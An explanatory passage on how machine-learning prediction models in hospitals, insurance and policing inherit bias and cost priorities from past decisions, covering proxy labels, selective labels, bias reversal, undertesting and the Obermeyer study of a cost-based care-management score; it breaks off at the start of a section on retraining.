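# How machine-learning systems inherit bias and cost priorities from past decisions

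## What is in the records that a model learns from?

Hospitals, insurers and public agencies use predictive models to help decide who gets a test, a bed, a payment or a place on a programme. A predictive model is a computer program that takes facts about a person and returns a number, usually an estimate of how likely something is to happen to them. In machine learning, a fitting procedure sets the model's rules, rather than a person writing them by hand. Developers give the procedure a large file of past cases, and it finds the combination of facts that best predicts how each case turned out.

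The training records come from institutions that were short of money, staff and time and had to choose whom to test, admit, refer or pay for. A model trained on these records can repeat those choices. For example, if a hospital sent a certain type of patient home for years because it had few beds, a model trained on its admissions will give that type of patient a low score, even though no programmer wrote a rule about beds. An inherited priority is a preference or resource rule that a model learns from past decisions in this way. Whether a model inherits one depends on what the records contain and which column the developers chose to predict.

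### One patient's record

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) lists the first-day hospital charges for one person with a heart attack. They include a heart tracing, a chest X-ray, two tests for troponin (a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle), two blood cultures, aspirin, the blood thinner heparin, a stool softener and a private room with a heart monitor.

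To train a model on this record, a developer turns each line into a number, such as 2 for the troponin tests and 1 for the aspirin, and enters 0 for every item on the hospital's price list that this patient did not get. These numbers are the inputs, along with details such as age and sex. The developer also needs a label, which is the recorded quantity that the model will predict. The label could be death in hospital, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Learning from many such pairs of inputs and label is called supervised learning.

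Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The fitting procedure adjusts the weights and the constant *b* until the scores match the labels as closely as possible across the whole file. A positive weight on troponin tests would mean that patients with more of these tests died more often, other inputs being equal, not that the tests harmed them. Neural networks replace the single sum with many layers of sums, but developers fit them to labels in the same way.

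A new patient then arrives and gets a score, say 0.12. Usually a specialist looks only at patients who score above a cut-off, such as 0.10. Managers often set the cut-off by how many specialists they have, which makes it a resource rule also. Anybody can see this rule and argue about it, but a resource rule built into the label is much harder to spot.

### Orders, charges and codes

Every line on the heart patient's list records something that staff did or supplied. It includes two troponin tests but not the troponin levels they measured. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call such entries "clinician-initiated" and distinguish them from measurements of the patient's body. An order for an unusual test reflects a doctor's worry, which can be more informative than the test result. For example, doctors usually have a reason for ordering a blood count in the middle of the night. Beaulieu-Jones and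 colleagues note that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count live longer, on average, than patients whose count was normal but was ordered at an odd hour.

They then tested how well a model could predict patients' outcomes from actions alone. Their data covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. It included demographic details, information available on arrival and the first day's charges, but no test results or vital signs. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who lived (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). For death in hospital, the charges model reached 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records, including notes. For readmission within 30 days the figures were 0.71 and 0.77, and for a long stay they were 0.82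 and 0.86.

The comparison is rough because the published model came from two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, while the charges model had only thirty minutes of data for a patient admitted at 11:30 p.m. Most of these differences should have hurt the charges model, which makes its accuracy more striking. Still, two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways, so the result doesn't prove that the full-record model was relying on signs of doctors' suspicions instead of signs of disease. But good accuracy is no evidence that it wasn't. The practical danger is that when a doctor fears a deadly condition and orders a test for it, the model could keep rating the patient as high-risk because of the order, even after the result comes back normal.

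The amount of data on a person also depends on how much care they have had. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, counted record entries for 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Compared with patients in the healthiest class on the scale anaesthetists use, those in the fourth class, who have severe disease, had about five times as many days with laboratory results and nearly seven times as many with medication orders. A researcher who excludes everyone with few entries therefore excludes mostly healthy people, and probably some sick people who got little care.

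An entry in a medical record depends on more than illness. The person has to reach a hospital, which takes insurance or money and a way of getting there. A doctor then has to decide to act. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2024), a review of the economics literature, starts from the fact that doctors often choose different treatments for similar patients. If the record is an insurance claim, the diagnosis code is also part of a request for payment. Some illness is never recorded. Discover's *How Bias Can Creep Into Health Care Algorithms and Data* quotes Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at Berkeley: "We almost never observe the thing that we really care about." The article points out that a heart attack without obvious symptoms never enters the patient's record if no doctor diagnoses it.

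### Ideal and actual targets

Even a heart attack has no column of its own in the records. In his slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) asks of any model that predicts heart attacks, "which variable is it predicting?" It could be a troponin level or a particular change on the heart tracing, and each would give a somewhat different set of patients.

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use these models, distinguishes a model's ideal target from its actual target. The ideal target is what the model should predict, given the decision it serves. The actual target is the variable its developers trained it to predict. Label choice bias occurs when differences between the two targets lead to people with the same needs being treated differently. The guide separates this from cases where a model has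 the right target but predicts it less accurately for some groups. For instance, the fingertip devices that estimate blood oxygen aim at the right quantity but are less accurate for Black patients, probably because their makers calibrated them mainly on White patients.

A developer can find an oxygen-type fault by checking accuracy for each group. That check misses label choice bias, because the model may predict the wrong thing very accurately for every group. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, no automatic test will find this bias, so a person has to state the ideal target and compare the model's scores with it.

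*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) puts the same distinction into symbols. Y* is what decision-makers care about, which the data do not contain, and Y is the recorded proxy that developers use instead. A model fitted to the records estimates P(Y | x), the probability of the proxy given the inputs, but users tend to read this estimate as P(Y* | x). How much the two probabilities differ depends on what sort of label the developers picked.

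A model can learn to predict the past decision itself. Digital Health Insights reports that researchers at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York trained a model on nearly 2 million past emergency visits to predict whether the hospital would admit a patient, and that it did so better than triage nurses. These predictions are useful for planning beds. Using them to decide who ought to be admitted would be circular, because a model with a perfect score would simply reproduce doctors' past decisions, whether the hospital was full or quiet that night.

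Developers can also choose a proxy such as cost, as the makers of some widely used care-management algorithms did to find patients with great health needs. Cost is a plausible proxy because sick people tend to have higher medical bills, but Guerdan and colleagues observe that putting someone on a treatment programme can raise their costs while improving their health. In that case the proxy (Y) rises as the need it stands for (Y*) falls.

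The label can instead be an outcome, such as death or a complication. Outcomes are closer to what patients care about and are usually the best label available, but they also depend on the care that people got at the time. Guerdan and colleagues stress that the data never contain what would have happened under the other decision. For some outcomes, the data contain nothing about people whom nobody tested or treated, a problem known as selective labels.

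Some labels fall under more than one of these headings. A recorded diagnosis is a doctor's judgment and a proxy for disease, and it exists only if someone examined the patient.

### The 2017 stroke study

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, built a model to show the effect such a label can have. A stroke can begin with a symptom as vague as dizziness, so a score that identifies patients at risk would be useful in an emergency department. They fitted a logistic regression to about 200,000 visits to one hospital's emergency department, an ordinary set-up that Beer also describes in *On the Hazards of Proxies II*. The inputs were demographic details and the diagnoses on file from the year before the visit, and the label was a stroke diagnosis in the week of the visit. They did not intend the model for use on patients.

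The inputs that raised the score most included an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, as doctors would expect. But they also included accidental injury, colonoscopy and sinusitis.

These all involve a visit to a doctor. Most people with blocked sinuses wait for them to clear, so those with "sinusitis" on file are largely people who seek care for small complaints and can get it. The label also depends on seeking care, because a stroke is recorded as a 1 only if the person went to hospital, a doctor suspected a stroke and tested for it, and somebody entered the code. The file has no row for someone who stayed at home with a stroke, and it has a 0 for someone whom the doctor sent home with a diagnosis of "migraine".

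For people who did reach the hospital, and assuming that nobody got the code without having had a stroke, the quantity that the model estimates breaks up like this:

P(coded stroke | x) = P(stroke | x) × P(tested | stroke, x) × P(coded | tested, stroke, x)

Suppose two patients have the same true stroke risk of 4% (the numbers here are invented). Doctors test 90% of strokes in people like the first patient and 50% in people like the second, and 95% of tested strokes get the code. A model that fits the data perfectly will score the first patient at 3.4% and the second at 1.9%. With a cut-off of 3%, only the first gets a closer look. More data of the same kind would make the scores more precise but would not correct them.

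Some zeros in such a file are really strokes, and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *ER Doctors Commonly Miss More Strokes Among Women* (2014) gives an idea of how many. The neurologist David Newman-Toker and his team linked emergency and inpatient records for 187,188 patients at 1,016 hospitals. Up to 12.7% of the people admitted for stroke had possibly been to an emergency department in the previous 30 days and gone home with the wrong diagnosis, or none. About half of the unexpected returns came within seven days, so a label with a one-week window would record roughly half of these missed strokes as strokes and the rest as healthy visits. Neither group includes people who never came back.

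Mullainathan and Obermeyer write that in health data "neither y nor x is measured perfectly", where y is the label and x the inputs. Patients' tendency to use medical care affects both, so the inputs really do predict the label, and the model appears to work well when its developers test it on other records from the same hospital. If only the inputs were faulty, and at random, the model would just predict less well.

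Some of the weight on those odd predictors could reflect real medical information. An "accidental injury" might be a fall caused by a small, undiagnosed stroke, and a headache filed under sinusitis might have been a warning sign. This explanation is less plausible for colonoscopy, which doctors often perform as routine screening on people who feel well. The weights alone don't show how much of each comes from disease and how much from use of care. The five-page paper is best taken as a demonstration of the mechanism, and it does not measure how many patients such a model would misdirect.

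### Prejudice, error and resource rules

A file that records doctors testing some people less than others doesn't show why they did so. One possible reason is prejudice against a group. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research in which doctors recommended less care for Black patients than they would have for White ones.

The records also contain honest mistakes. Most doctors who wrongly sent home patients with dizziness believed the patient had an ear infection. Such mistakes can affect some groups more than others without any ill will, for example if a group more often has symptoms that textbooks treat as atypical.

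The records also reflect resource rules, such as a budget, a bed limit or a payment scheme, that shape decisions. Baicker and Obermeyer (2022) describe the standard economic account, called moral hazard, in which doctors provide more care when they earn more from it and patients use more when they pay less. This explains overuse well enough, but they point out that it can't explain why patients so often miss out on care that is both valuable and well reimbursed. They explain that with "behavioral hazard", which covers non-financial influences on a decision, including mistakes of judgment.

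A rule for saving resources need not harm anyone. At the Mayo Clinic, doctors sorted stroke patients by risk so that fewer of them would use intensive-care beds. Advisory Board (2018) reports that they monitored 166 of 448 patients elsewhere in the hospital, and that the net cost of care fell by about 10% with no harm to outcomes. A model trained on those bed assignments would learn a sensible rule. But in a hospital whose ordinary wards have fewer nurses and monitors, the model would score the same patients the same way and could send them somewhere unsafe.

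The motives are hard to tell apart afterwards because they leave similar records. If most of a hospital's tests for some condition come back negative, its doctors may be ordering tests because they pay well. But *Are We Over-Testing?*, an economics paper on doctors' decisions, points out that doctors who merely misjudged patients' risk would produce the same low rate of positive results. A model fitted to the orders would be the same in both cases.

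Separating the motives takes information from outside the decision. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that emergency doctors in Florida missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. That gap alone would not establish prejudice, since the patients might have differed in risk or symptoms. But researchers can often work out later that a patient had a stroke, even when the first doctor missed it. Philip and Ozkaya could therefore predict each patient's risk without relying on the first doctor's diagnosis, and then compare whom the doctors tested with who was at risk.

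## When does a model inherit the bias of past decisions?

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, worked out mathematically when a model inherits the bias of the past decisions it is trained on. They found that the same biased decisions can bias a model against a group or in its favor, depending on which label the developers choose and whose records they train on. The common saying "bias in, bias out" is therefore not always true. If emergency doctors in Florida test Black patients for stroke too rarely, a model trained on their records will not necessarily underestimate Black patients' risk.

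### Selective labels

Many decisions determine whether anyone learns the outcome. A police officer finds out whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only by searching them, and a bank finds out whether a borrower repays only by making the loan. The records therefore contain outcomes only for the people whom past decision-makers chose to search or lend to, a problem known as selective labels.

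Missing outcomes also make it hard to check a finished model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of lending, where a bank can measure a credit model's errors only on the applicants it approved. Researchers have found that such checks misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of lending models for applicants as a whole.

The simplest way for a developer to deal with the blanks is to predict the past decision itself, because every record includes one. The developer can also fill the blanks with zeros, which treats every unsearched pedestrian as innocent and every untested patient as healthy, or drop the records with blanks and train on the rest.

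### The threshold rule

Rambachan and Roth set out their argument using the example of police searches. In their model, X is what the file records about a pedestrian, such as age, sex, and the time and place of the stop. R is 1 if the person is African American and 0 if they are white, and Y is 1 if they are carrying contraband. U is what the officer notices but doesn't write down, such as the person's behavior.

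The officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost *c* for each search. A biased officer also gets an extra payoff τ (the Greek letter tau) from searching an African American. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, although τ can stand for a mistaken belief as well as for dislike. The officer searches whenever the expected gain covers the cost, which gives the rule

search if E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

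The left side is the chance that the pedestrian has contraband, given everything the officer knows. If *c* is 0.20 and τ is 0.05, for example, the officer searches white pedestrians when that chance is at least 20% and African American pedestrians when it is at least 15%.

The developer sees X and R for everyone and Y for the people searched, but never U. Rambachan and Roth ask how a model's scores for African Americans change as τ grows. Scores for white people stay the same, because τ doesn't affect which of them are searched.

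### The three theorems

If the developer trains the model to predict the search itself, the model estimates what share of people with a given record the police searched. When τ rises, officers search everyone they would have searched before and some others, so this share rises or stays the same. More biased police therefore produce higher scores for African Americans, and the model inherits the bias.

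The result is the same if the developer counts unsearched people as innocent, so that the label is 1 only when an officer searched someone and found something. An extra search can only leave a label at 0 or raise it to 1, so the average label for African Americans can't fall as τ rises. Rambachan and Roth cite the 2017 stroke study as a medical example of this kind of label.

Training only on people whom the police searched has the opposite effect. For a person with record *x*, the model's score is

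E[Y | x, R, searched] = μ + E[U* | U* ≥ T], with T = c − τR − μ

μ is the average risk of everyone with that record and race, and U* is how far the unrecorded signs put one person above or below that average. T is how far above the average a person's risk must be before an officer searches them. Officers search people who look suspicious, so the second term is usually positive and the model overestimates the general population's risk. As τ rises, T falls, and officers also search African Americans who look less suspicious, which lowers the average risk among those searched. If τ is as large as *c*, officers search every African American, the second term disappears, and the model learns their true average risk.

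So the more biased the police were, the fewer African Americans a search rule based on this model would select. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It happens because every label in the file is correct and the officers' bias affects only who is in the file. If the developer instead predicts searches or fills in zeros, the bias affects the labels too.

In hiring, lending and medical testing, bias against a group usually means fewer labels for it. A biased manager sets a higher bar, c + τ, for Black applicants. The few who are hired are unusually strong in ways their files don't record, so a model trained on employees' performance will rate Black applicants highly. The same effect can hurt a group that past decision-makers favoured. If a college set a lower bar for some applicants, the students it admitted from that group will on average do less well than their files suggest, and a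 model trained on their results will mark down later applicants from that group.

### A worked example with medical tests

In an invented example, two groups of patients, A and B, have records that are identical apart from the group. A sign that doctors can see but don't record, such as how ill a patient looks, splits each group in the same way. Half the patients have a 5% risk of the disease, 30% have a 15% risk and 20% have a 30% risk. The average risk in each group is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.13.

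Doctors test patients in group A from a risk of 10% upwards, but patients in group B only from 20%. They therefore test half of group A and a fifth of group B. A developer who includes the group among the inputs will get these scores:

| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a doctor ordered the test | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A positive test, counting the untested as healthy | 0.105 | 0.06 |
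| A positive test, among tested patients only | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| True risk | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The 0.105 for group A comes from the two bands that doctors tested, 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.30. Group B has only 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, because doctors never found the cases in its middle band. Dividing by the share tested gives scores among tested patients of 0.105 / 0.5 = 0.21 for group A and 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.30 for group B.

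None of these models gives the right answer. If the hospital counts untested patients as healthy and tests everyone who scores at least 0.10, it will test all of group A and none of group B. If it trains on tested patients and uses a cut-off of 0.25, it will test all of group B and none of group A. The two groups are equally sick, so the second model is as unfair to group A as the first is to group B.

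A model trained on biased officers' searches can therefore still be unfair to African Americans, even when bias reversal occurs. Rambachan and Roth claim only that a model trained in the same way on unbiased officers' searches would be even more unfair to them.

### The stop-and-frisk simulation

New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme allowed police to stop and search people in the street. Rambachan and Roth used its public records from 2008 to 2013, which cover over 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. The records include the officer's stated reason for each stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". Rambachan and Roth withheld this reason from their final models so it could serve as the unrecorded information U.

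Rambachan and Roth kept only the stops of African Americans and non-Hispanic whites that led to a search, and split these at random into two parts. They fitted a logistic regression on one part to estimate the chance of contraband from all the facts, including the stated reason. They then used it to estimate that chance for each person in the other part, and treated everyone below a threshold as if the police had not searched them. They created bias by setting a lower threshold for African Americans than for whites, and could control the amount. Half of the people in the file always remained searched, while the African American share of those searches varied from 80% to 95%.

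At each level of bias, they trained the three kinds of model and counted how many African Americans fell in the riskier half of the predictions. As the bias grew, this number fell for the model trained only on searched people, but rose for the model that predicted searches and the one that counted unsearched people as innocent.

The simulation shows that the theorems' predictions can hold without infinite data or a perfect model, since they held with real records and an ordinary logistic regression. It can't show that real officers follow the threshold rule, because Rambachan and Roth used that rule to create the bias. The records also include only people whom real officers had already chosen, with whatever bias those officers had.

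### When bias reversal fails

Bias reversal happens only when doctors or officers know something the file leaves out. Suppose the sign in the worked example were recorded. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, show that a model trained only on tested patients could then learn the true risk, because patients with the same record would have the same risk whether or not a doctor tested them. The model would score group A's middle band at 15%, with no reversal. Its scores for group B's middle band would still be guesses, since doctors tested nobody there. Chang and Wiens offer a training method that corrects for uneven testing without discarding the untested patients' records.

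The recorded outcomes also have to be accurate. Rambachan and Roth point out that their result doesn't cover cases where police fabricate evidence against African Americans or ignore it when the suspect is white. In medicine, the equivalent would be a test that misses more cases in one group. A model trained on the tested patients would then inherit the test's errors.

Reversal also depends on how well the decision-maker judges risk. Rambachan and Roth prove that it still occurs when officers' risk estimates contain random errors, as long as the errors meet a condition that normally distributed errors satisfy. They warn that it may not occur if officers rely on stereotypes or make larger random errors for one group than for another. In the worked example, if doctors can't read the sign in group B and test a random fifth of the group, the tested patients will have an average risk of 13%. A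 model trained on tested patients will then predict a risk of 13% for group B and 21% for group A, which again ranks group B lower.

Non-random errors seem likely in practice. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors both over-test and under-test for heart attack. They suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A model trained only on tested patients could therefore still disadvantage a group whose heart attacks less often start with chest pain.

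The theorems also assume that the model has each person's race as an input. If the law forbids this, the results still hold when the other inputs reveal race completely. Rambachan and Roth show that the gap between the groups can move in either direction when those inputs reveal race only in part.

Even when a model reverses past bias, the institution doesn't always benefit. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares a bias-reversing model with a bias-transmitting one for a firm that hires over time. The bias-reversing model did better when past discrimination was mild but worse when it was severe. One plausible reason is that a severely biased manager hires only exceptional people from the disfavored group, who are a poor guide to its other applicants.

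### Undertesting

Developers of clinical models often count untested patients as negative, so these models are more likely to inherit the bias of past decisions than to reverse it. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, give the example of models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many of these models take their labels from laboratory tests, so untested patients are negative by definition. Developers usually justify this by saying that a model trained only on tested patients might not work for others.

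Chang and colleagues use the term "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between two groups, because a missing test censors, or hides, the true outcome. Undertesting means that doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. In symbols, there is undertesting of group 1 relative to group 0 if

∫ max(0, P₀(t | r) − P₁(t | r)) dr > 0

where P₀(t | r) is the chance that a patient in group 0 with risk *r* gets the test. The integral adds up the gaps at every level of risk, and the "max" stops gaps in group 1's favour from cancelling out gaps against it.

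Testing rates alone can't show whether a group is undertested. A group may get fewer tests because it is healthier, and a sicker group should get more tests than others, so equal rates can still leave it undertested. Undertesting does less harm if it affects only people without the disease, since doctors then miss no cases.

Chang and colleagues then asked when undertesting makes a model rank patients worse in one group than in the other. They compared the AUC within each group, and also the chance that a sick patient from one group scores above a healthy patient from the other. A difference in either measure counts as a performance gap. They considered three settings:

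- **The groups have the same mix of inputs, and the same inputs mean the same risk.** There is no gap, however unevenly doctors test, because the model doesn't know who belongs to which group and can't work it out.
- **The groups have different inputs, but the same inputs mean the same risk.** One group might have more high blood pressure, for instance. There is no gap if doctors undertest only the lower-risk group, or if the undertesting misses no cases. A gap can appear when they undertest the higher-risk group, which has most of the cases.
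- **The groups have the same mix of inputs, but the same inputs mean different risks.** Heart attacks, for example, can cause different symptoms in women and men. There is no gap if the testing rule in each group gives the inputs the same relative weights as the disease does. Doctors may then set the bar too high, but the patients they miss are those nearest the bottom of the true ranking. A gap can appear if doctors judge women by symptoms typical of men.

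If the developer removes the group from the inputs, the worked example belongs to the setting with no differences. If the groups are also the same size and the developer counts untested patients as healthy, every patient scores 0.0825, halfway between 0.105 and 0.06. The model treats the groups equally, but the score is well below the true risk of 0.13, and a hospital with a cut-off of 0.10 would test nobody. Ranking measures can't detect this fault because they depend only on the order of the scores.

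Chang and colleagues' proofs about groups that differ rely on strong assumptions: that the inputs perfectly separate the sick from the healthy, and that doctors follow a fixed threshold except for a small random chance of testing anyone. In their simulations, the performance gap grew as doctors undertested the higher-risk group more. When doctors undertested the lower-risk group instead, the difference in AUC never exceeded 0.01, even when they missed nearly all of that group's cases. When the same inputs meant different risks for different groups, the gap grew as the testing rule diverged from the true pattern of disease.

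### Testing rates in two hospitals

Chang and colleagues also looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a public set of records from a Boston hospital that many developers use to train clinical models. It covers 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were less likely to get seven of the nine common tests examined. The rates for White and Black patients were 73.7% and 68.2% for a complete blood count, 71.3% and 63.7% for a basic metabolic panel, and 15.2% and 13.0% for blood cultures, which detect infections in the blood. The differences for troponin and D-dimer (a test for blood clots) were not statistically significant.

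Chang and colleagues say that these differences in testing rates don't prove undertesting. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), suggests that much of the difference has other causes. It covered emergency visits at the Boston hospital and at one in Michigan. White patients in Boston had a median age of 55, against 46 for Black patients, and this alone would lead doctors to test White patients more. When the researchers paired White and Black patients with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score, the gap for blood counts in Boston fell from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. Blood cultures were still just under one point more common in White patients at both hospitals, but troponin tests were about two points more common in Black patients.

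Matching on triage score can hide some undertesting, because nurses may give Black patients less urgent scores for the same condition. But repeating the analysis without the triage score gave similar results. About half of Black patients' visits in Boston and three in ten in Michigan had no match, so the analysis also left those out. On this evidence, these hospitals probably undertest Black patients for some tests, but by much less than the raw rates suggest, and they test Black patients more often for troponin. A developer can't assume that every label from the same hospital is biased against the same group.

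### Cases that the records miss

Uneven testing can also come from sensible medical rules. Doctors closely monitor the kidneys of people with diabetes because the disease can damage them. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that in British records, the odds of having a standard urine test for kidney damage were about ten times as high for patients with diabetes as for those without. They estimated that if doctors tested both groups equally often, there would be about 155 diagnoses in patients without diabetes for every 100 that an ordinary model predicts. The estimate depends on their statistical model of undiagnosed disease, but it shows how reasonable testing priorities can lead a prediction model to underestimate risk for everyone outside the priority group.

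UK Biobank, a large British research project, provides more direct evidence because it tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not they seemed ill. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of those whose blood sugar was in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of diabetes. The equivalent figures were 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anaemia. Some of these people had borderline values that a doctor might reasonably not have recorded as a diagnosis.

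Jeong and colleagues then trained models to find people with unrecorded disease. Some were trained on recorded diagnoses, with everyone else counted as healthy, and others on the blood tests. Among the 10% of people with the highest scores, the models trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than those trained on blood tests. Part of that difference arises because the two kinds of model were trained on different sets of people. When the people were the same, models trained on diagnoses alone found 8% to 20% fewer cases than models whose labels also included the blood-test cases.

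For diabetes, the two models did equally well for white participants, but among non-white participants the model trained on diagnoses found 32% of unrecorded cases, while the model trained on blood tests found 89%. To find more cases, the model trained on blood tests selected 74% of non-white participants for testing instead of 26%, and only about 3% of those selected had blood sugar in the diabetes range. Some of the extra cases may not be missed diabetes, because South Asian and Black people can have higher readings on this test at the same blood sugar level.

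The bias was reversed in the anaemia records. Among people whose blood showed anaemia, 57% of non-white participants already had it on record, compared with 36% of white participants, and the most deprived fifth were also more likely to have a record than the least deprived. Jeong and colleagues couldn't tell why. They also found that checking models against later diagnoses can favour the wrong one. Of their main anaemia models, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who already had anaemia when they enrolled.

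## What went wrong when spending stood for medical need?

A disease is missing from the records if no doctor looked for it. Spending records have no such gaps, because an insurer knows what it paid for every member, even if the amount was zero. A model that predicts spending therefore avoids the problem of selective labels, but can still inherit bias. The best-known example is a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the score predicted medical spending.

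### How the score selected patients

High-risk care management programmes help people with complex health needs, often several long-term illnesses at once. Patients get specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits so that staff can act before a serious complication develops, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. This help is expensive, and a hospital can offer it to only a few people.

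Ideally, health systems would pick the patients who would gain most from the programme. That gain is hard to estimate, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain most, and predict needs instead.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a large academic hospital that bought its predictions from a commercial developer. The software scored each patient during the programme's enrolment periods and automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary-care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

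The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Of these patients, 71% had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. All were under risk-based contracts, in which a hospital typically loses money if its patients' care costs more than expected. Unusually, the researchers also had the score's inputs and label and the patients' medical records, so they could look for the cause of any bias.

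### Why the developer predicted cost

Cost was an ordinary choice. "It's available in many data sets, and you don't need to do any cleaning," Obermeyer told Scientific American. The programme was also partly meant to save money, so it made sense to look for the patients who would cost the most.

The rest of the industry also used spending to stand for medical need. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply these tools, as a group, to about 200 million Americans a year.

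People who use such a score may not know that it predicts cost. In their later playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues imagine an analyst who asks a hospital team which variable its "risk engine" predicts. The team says it predicts risk, and the analyst finds the actual variable only in the developer's promotional material.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

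A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers did not count deaths, but extrapolation from earlier research on these measures suggests a 7.6% difference in death rates from the blood pressure gap and a 30% difference from the blood sugar gap.

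Costs, by contrast, were similar for Black and White patients with similar scores. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore well calibrated for cost in both groups and would have passed an ordinary accuracy check.

The averages for the whole sample help explain how both results can be true. Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They went to the emergency department nearly twice as often and had fewer outpatient visits. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses.

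### From lower spending to a lower score

Suppose that yearly spending rises with the number of chronic conditions, *H*, and that group B gets less care than group A at every level of illness:

spending in group A = a + bH

spending in group B = a + bH − d

Here *a* is what a person with no conditions spends, *b* is what each condition adds, and *d* is the shortfall in group B. A perfect cost model gives two people the same score when they will spend the same amount. Setting the two lines equal gives

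H(group B) − H(group A) = d / b

So at any score, people in group B have *d/b* more conditions. If *d* is $1,800, close to the hospital's figure, and each condition adds $1,800 (an invented value for *b*), the difference is one condition. Real spending doesn't rise by the same amount with each condition, so the formula can't predict the size of the gap in a real hospital. But it shows that a more accurate cost model would not remove the gap.

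The model can pick up the shortfall even if race is not one of its inputs. Patients who have trouble getting care see fewer specialists and have fewer procedures, so their claims are fewer and cost less. In the training data, people with such claims also tend to have low spending the next year, so the model gives them low scores. The forecasts are usually right, because whatever kept these patients from getting care is still there. The error comes when the hospital reads a low forecast as a sign of good health.

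In his MIT lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, Autor (2025) describes the problem as a label that may be correct on average across all patients but is too low for Black patients and too high for White patients. He adds that this can happen whenever the other inputs partly reveal race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. That change would not have helped here, because race was never an input.

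The study does not establish why Black patients cost less at the same level of illness. Lack of insurance can't be the reason, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors also contribute. They cite a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to a Black or a White doctor, accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

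### The simulated rise from 17.7% to 46.5%

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. The researchers ran a simulation to show how the gap in illness affected this share. They swapped a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the next two patients in line were equally sick. After the swaps, Black patients made up 46.5% of those above the cut-off.

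The 46.5% is better understood as a measure of how much the two groups differed in health around the cut-off than as the share a fair score would select, which is how people often quote it. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have in the year being forecast, which no model can know in advance. It also swapped patients in one direction only, so a sick White patient below the cut-off never replaced a healthier patient above it.

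It also describes the patients the score picked out, not those who joined the programme. The phrase "receiving additional help" in the paper's abstract makes this distinction unclear.

### Retraining on other labels

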